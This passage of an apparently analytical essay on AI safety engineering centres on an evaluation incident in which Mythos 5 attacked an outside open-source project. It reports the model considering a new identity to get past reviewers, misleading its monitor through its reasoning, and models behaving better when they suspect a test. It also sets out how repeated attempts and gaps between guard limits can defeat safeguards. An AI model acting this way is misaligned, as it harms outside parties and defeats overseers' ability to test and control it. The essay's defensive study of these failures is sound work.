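| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's perfect score less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model may overcome the obstacles. OpenAI's two later models did attack more often, but GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model reasoned in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

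Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic cites improved training as a possible cause, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, testers will measure an attack rate of 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test in 95% of runs, they will measure 0.5%. The measured rate is 16 times lower, but both models attack equally often in real use, where neither suspects a test.

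Models' awareness of being tested is increasing. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, which a safety engineer would need.

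### Which safeguards were switched off

AISI had removed some of the usual protections to measure the most the models could do, and others were missing because nobody had thought them necessary.

| Safeguard | Its state in July |
|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | Deliberately off, so that models could download tools |
| The developers' filters against hacking | Deliberately off |
| Monitoring designed to watch each run live | Absent |
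| An instruction to leave outsiders alone | Absent |
| A check that the task could be solved as intended | Inadequate |
| Isolation from AISI's other systems | In place, and no model tried to break it |
| Human review by the open-source project | In place, and it stopped the code |

This is a good reason not to use Mythos 5's rate of misbehavior, 9 of 43 runs, to predict what customers will see. The runs also weren't independent. AISI found that one agent had left public messages and accounts that later agents on the same challenge discovered and used, so one bad run could make later ones more likely.

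The incident was partly an ordinary lapse in test security. But with the outer barriers gone, little except the model's training protected the public from the exercise, so the incident also accidentally tested how well training works as a safeguard by itself. AISI acknowledges that it had not given the models explicit instructions about outsiders because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed them.

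### Where the assumptions gave way

The exercise's stated operating conditions allowed the models to attack only the simulated network, but this limit was only in the instructions, and nothing in the network connection enforced it. Stated conditions can also be false. In four other incidents, Anthropic found that evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

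The assumption that failures don't respond to safeguards held up less well. If a reviewer catches 99% of harmful changes, a single careless mistake has a 1% chance of getting through, but an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That chance could be higher if the agent learns from each rejection. The reviewer can restore much of the protection by blocking the source after the first harmful attempt, but this fails if the agent can return under a new name. In July, Mythos 5 considered adopting a new identity after people challenged its code.

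Monitors can also be misled by the reasoning of the model they check. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion, from a separate incident, that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. This is a common-cause failure, like the correlated errors of two models that check each other's work, because the argument that accompanied the harmful act would also have misled the monitor. A monitor that looked only at which outside computers the agent contacted would not have this weakness.

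Researchers had the complete record of the model's written reasoning and could rerun the incident as often as they liked, which is more than air crash investigators can do. They still can't say whether the reasoning drove the behaviour, or why later models improved. Without knowing the cause, a developer can't be sure that a change in training has removed it.

The incident also shows how quickly a sensible judgement can go out of date. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash, and its design changed only when engineers changed it. AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of Mythos 5 less than three months after the incident, which is fast for an investigation, but Anthropic had already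 released Mythos 5.1 by then, and Mythos 5.2 followed within weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its assessment's limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

The last assumption held, since people survived the first failure and are studying it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding live monitoring. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used simulations to test for the same kind of behaviour and warned that the model attacked more often than its predecessors (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Engineers are supposed to learn from failure in this way. But AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on alert people. A more capable model might have deceived the maintainer, and then there might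 have been no obvious failure to study.

### Specifying the use first

Many safety engineers think their methods work for AI if developers apply them properly. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers have confused safety with alignment. A model is aligned if it does what people intend, which engineers would call a system requirement. Safety means not harming a system's surroundings, and a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended.

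Khlaaf uses a self-driving car to illustrate the difference between system requirements and safety requirements. One system requirement is that the car must move into the correct lane before a turn. One safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still violate the second.

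To write the second kind of requirement, engineers have to know where the system will operate. Khlaaf therefore proposes that AI developers borrow an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the specific conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. Without this description, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. Once the domain is defined, an auditor can ask which hazards arise within it and how the system might leave it.

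The online shop's agent could have a domain that allows it to change the shop's own code, during working hours, on one test server and one live server, but not to contact anyone outside the company. The engineers can check each part. They might discover that the live server can send email, so the agent can contact outsiders even though its domain excludes this.

The July incident supports Khlaaf on that point, because comparing the intended domain with the actual connections would have exposed the gap. But AISI's exercise was about as narrow a use as a frontier model gets, and the model still went outside the intended domain. A self-driving car doesn't search for a way around the limits of its domain, but a capable agent may, so a specification does little unless something other than the agent enforces it. Khlaaf's method, like STPA, also covers only one deployment at a time, so it is less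 useful to the developer of a general-purpose model.

### Trusting the model little

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, start from the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They divide the work into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Identify the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
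6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Argue, with evidence, that all this is enough.

They report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed at verification, the seventh step. They attribute all accidents caused by aircraft systems to mistakes in the fifth step, often combined with mistakes in earlier ones. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

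AI makes both the strong and the weak parts of this process harder. Engineers don't know in detail how a trained model works, so they struggle with the sixth and seventh steps. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know the environment the model will be used in, so it has to leave the first five steps to whoever builds the model into a product. Bloomfield and Rushby compare corporate and national safety frameworks to "the fox guarding the henhouse" because they found that the frameworks relied on weak evidence, such as tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and on adjustments to the model itself.

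Bloomfield and Rushby propose assuming that the model may fail and putting something simpler and better understood around it. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, keeps pressure, temperature and a few other quantities inside a region that engineers know to be safe, without needing a detailed picture of the core. They call such a region a viability domain and the component that enforces it a guard.

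For the online shop, a guard could suspend the agent if refunds exceeded $10,000 in an hour. This limit would work whether the agent had misread a price list or obeyed a fraudster. But refunds of $9,000 an hour would never trigger it, and would total about $1.5 million in a week. The shop would also need a weekly limit, and perhaps one for each customer. An agent that adapts to safeguards can find the gaps between these limits, so the guard's designers need to consider deliberate evasion as well as accidents.

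A guard also has to measure something that corresponds to harm. Pressure in a reactor and money in a shop both do, but no instrument can measure whether a persuasive email is honest. A second language model could check the email, but it would be another poorly understood component. Designers can restrict which people an agent may write to, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

The July incident nevertheless supports this position best. The models needed the internet only to download tools, so a network rule that allowed downloads from a few approved sources and blocked everything else would probably have prevented the attack on the project, without anyone having to understand Mythos 5. AISI already used such fine-grained controls in its other evaluations. After the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

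### Reliability without understanding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the comparison with other engineering goes very far, because high-reliability engineering depends on an understanding of the system that engineers don't have for AI. When a part of a guidance system fails a test, engineers can usually trace the failure to a physical cause, fix it, and work out what else it affects. They also know what the part should do in every situation that matters. For an AI system expected to run a company or invent new technology, nobody can write down the right behaviour in advance, let alone verify it.

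One answer is that engineers have often made useful things reliable before they understood them. Wöhler, a railway engineer, broke axles under repeated loads and derived safe limits from the results, decades before anyone could explain how the cracks grew. Nobody understands pilots' brains in detail, yet airlines make pilots reliable enough through training, checklists and a second person in the cockpit.

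That answer works for many present uses of AI, but it assumes that a model, like an axle, behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If a model acts differently when it detects a test, a thousand good results may be little help in predicting how it will act on its next unsupervised job. Pilots can also behave better in front of an examiner, but people have long experience of one another, and one pilot's bad habits don't appear in every cockpit at once, as a model's flaws can wherever it is used.

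How far Byrnes's objection applies therefore depends on what the system can do if its guards fail. A company can safely use a poorly understood model to sort its invoices, because the company can limit the damage without relying on the model. If an AI system could defeat any guard its owners could build, they could use it safely only if they understood the system itself, and Bloomfield and Rushby's approach would help little.

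### Systems that improve through stress

Others think robustness and resilience are too modest as goals. In his 2012 book *Antifragile*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb used the word for things that gain from disorder, as muscles do from exercise. Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee applied the idea to AI in a 2025 position paper. They argue that fixed benchmarks and one-off tests don't account for changing conditions, and that an AI system's ability to handle rare and unfamiliar events should grow over time. They think developers should use today's surprises to prepare for larger ones.

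The best argument for learning from each shock is that every fixed defence eventually goes out of date. A system that faces 50 shocks, each with a 5% chance of destroying it, has about an 8% chance of surviving them all. If its owners learn enough from each shock to cut the risk from the next by a tenth, that chance rises to about 60%.

But the same example shows the idea's limits. Learning can't reduce the risk from the first shock, and the first ten shocks, which come before the owners have learned much, account for about 28 percentage points of the remaining 40% chance of destruction. A vaccine improves the body's defences because it is a weakened version of the threat, and somebody has to arrange for an AI system's lessons to be similarly mild. AISI's simulated exercises are mild by design, but its July incident was mild partly by luck.

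An AI system that keeps learning from stress may also learn the wrong thing. If developers train a model on the occasions when they caught it misbehaving, it may stop misbehaving, or it may get better at telling when somebody is watching. Either way, its test scores would improve by the same amount. Each round of learning also changes the model, which makes earlier test results less relevant.

For now, aiming for antifragile organisations is safer than aiming for antifragile models. After July, AISI improved its network controls and monitoring, and it can check whether those changes work. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million old transcripts for cases like its own four incidents and found no others of similar or worse severity. Such searches let an organisation learn from failures that did no visible damage at the time.

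### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

Most organisations don't build or test frontier models, but AI can still change the conditions their systems have to withstand. For example, people recorded more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

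Most of these flaws had been in the software for some time, and AI has only made them easier to find. Defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, but until they finish, attackers also know where to look.

So far, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the total has roughly doubled, so attackers are using about twice as many flaws. At that share, 100,000 recorded flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025's total. The share may also rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn, and it includes only attacks that somebody has noticed.

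Repairs are falling behind the discovery of software flaws with AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded repair. Some of the rest may be recent, minor or already fixed without anyone updating the ledger, but the gap is so large that outdated records probably don't explain most of it.

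Open-source maintainers are approaching saturation, like Waymo's remote agents during the San Francisco blackout. If a maintainer who can handle ten reports a month starts to receive 16, the backlog reaches 72 after a year. Maintainers also check proposed changes for malicious code. One of them stopped Mythos 5 in July, but a maintainer with 72 unread reports might check less carefully.

Organisations that use the software have a different problem, which is choosing which repairs to install first. A hypothetical hospital learns of 200 flaws a month in its equipment and has time to repair 40. If attackers exploit 1.4% of the flaws, that is about three a month. If the staff choose repairs at random, they will leave about 27 exploited flaws unrepaired over a year. If they rank the flaws well enough that each month's top 40 include nine-tenths of those attackers will exploit, they will leave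 about three unrepaired over the year.

Even three may be too many, and no ranking covers a flaw that attackers find first. The hospital still needs protections that work whichever flaw an attacker uses. It can keep infusion pumps on a separate network, store backups where an intruder can't delete them, and practise working on paper. After its own incident, AISI similarly advised organisations to get the security basics right and to be cautious with code from outside. These measures don't require the hospital to understand frontier AI, and they would help equally against a human attacker.

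But this resilience is unevenly spread. A large company can hire more engineers and buy AI tools to write repairs, while a two-person software project or a small hospital may have no spare capacity. The large company may well use the small project's code. AI developers can find flaws faster than others can fix them. The same may happen after the December discoveries in cryptography, which will force many organisations to replace equipment sooner than planned. If a developer paid for repairs as well as searches, more of the cost would fall on the organisation that sets the pace of discovery. The developer could also hold back new reports when a maintainer's backlog is full, but an attacker might then find the flaws before the maintainer hears of them.
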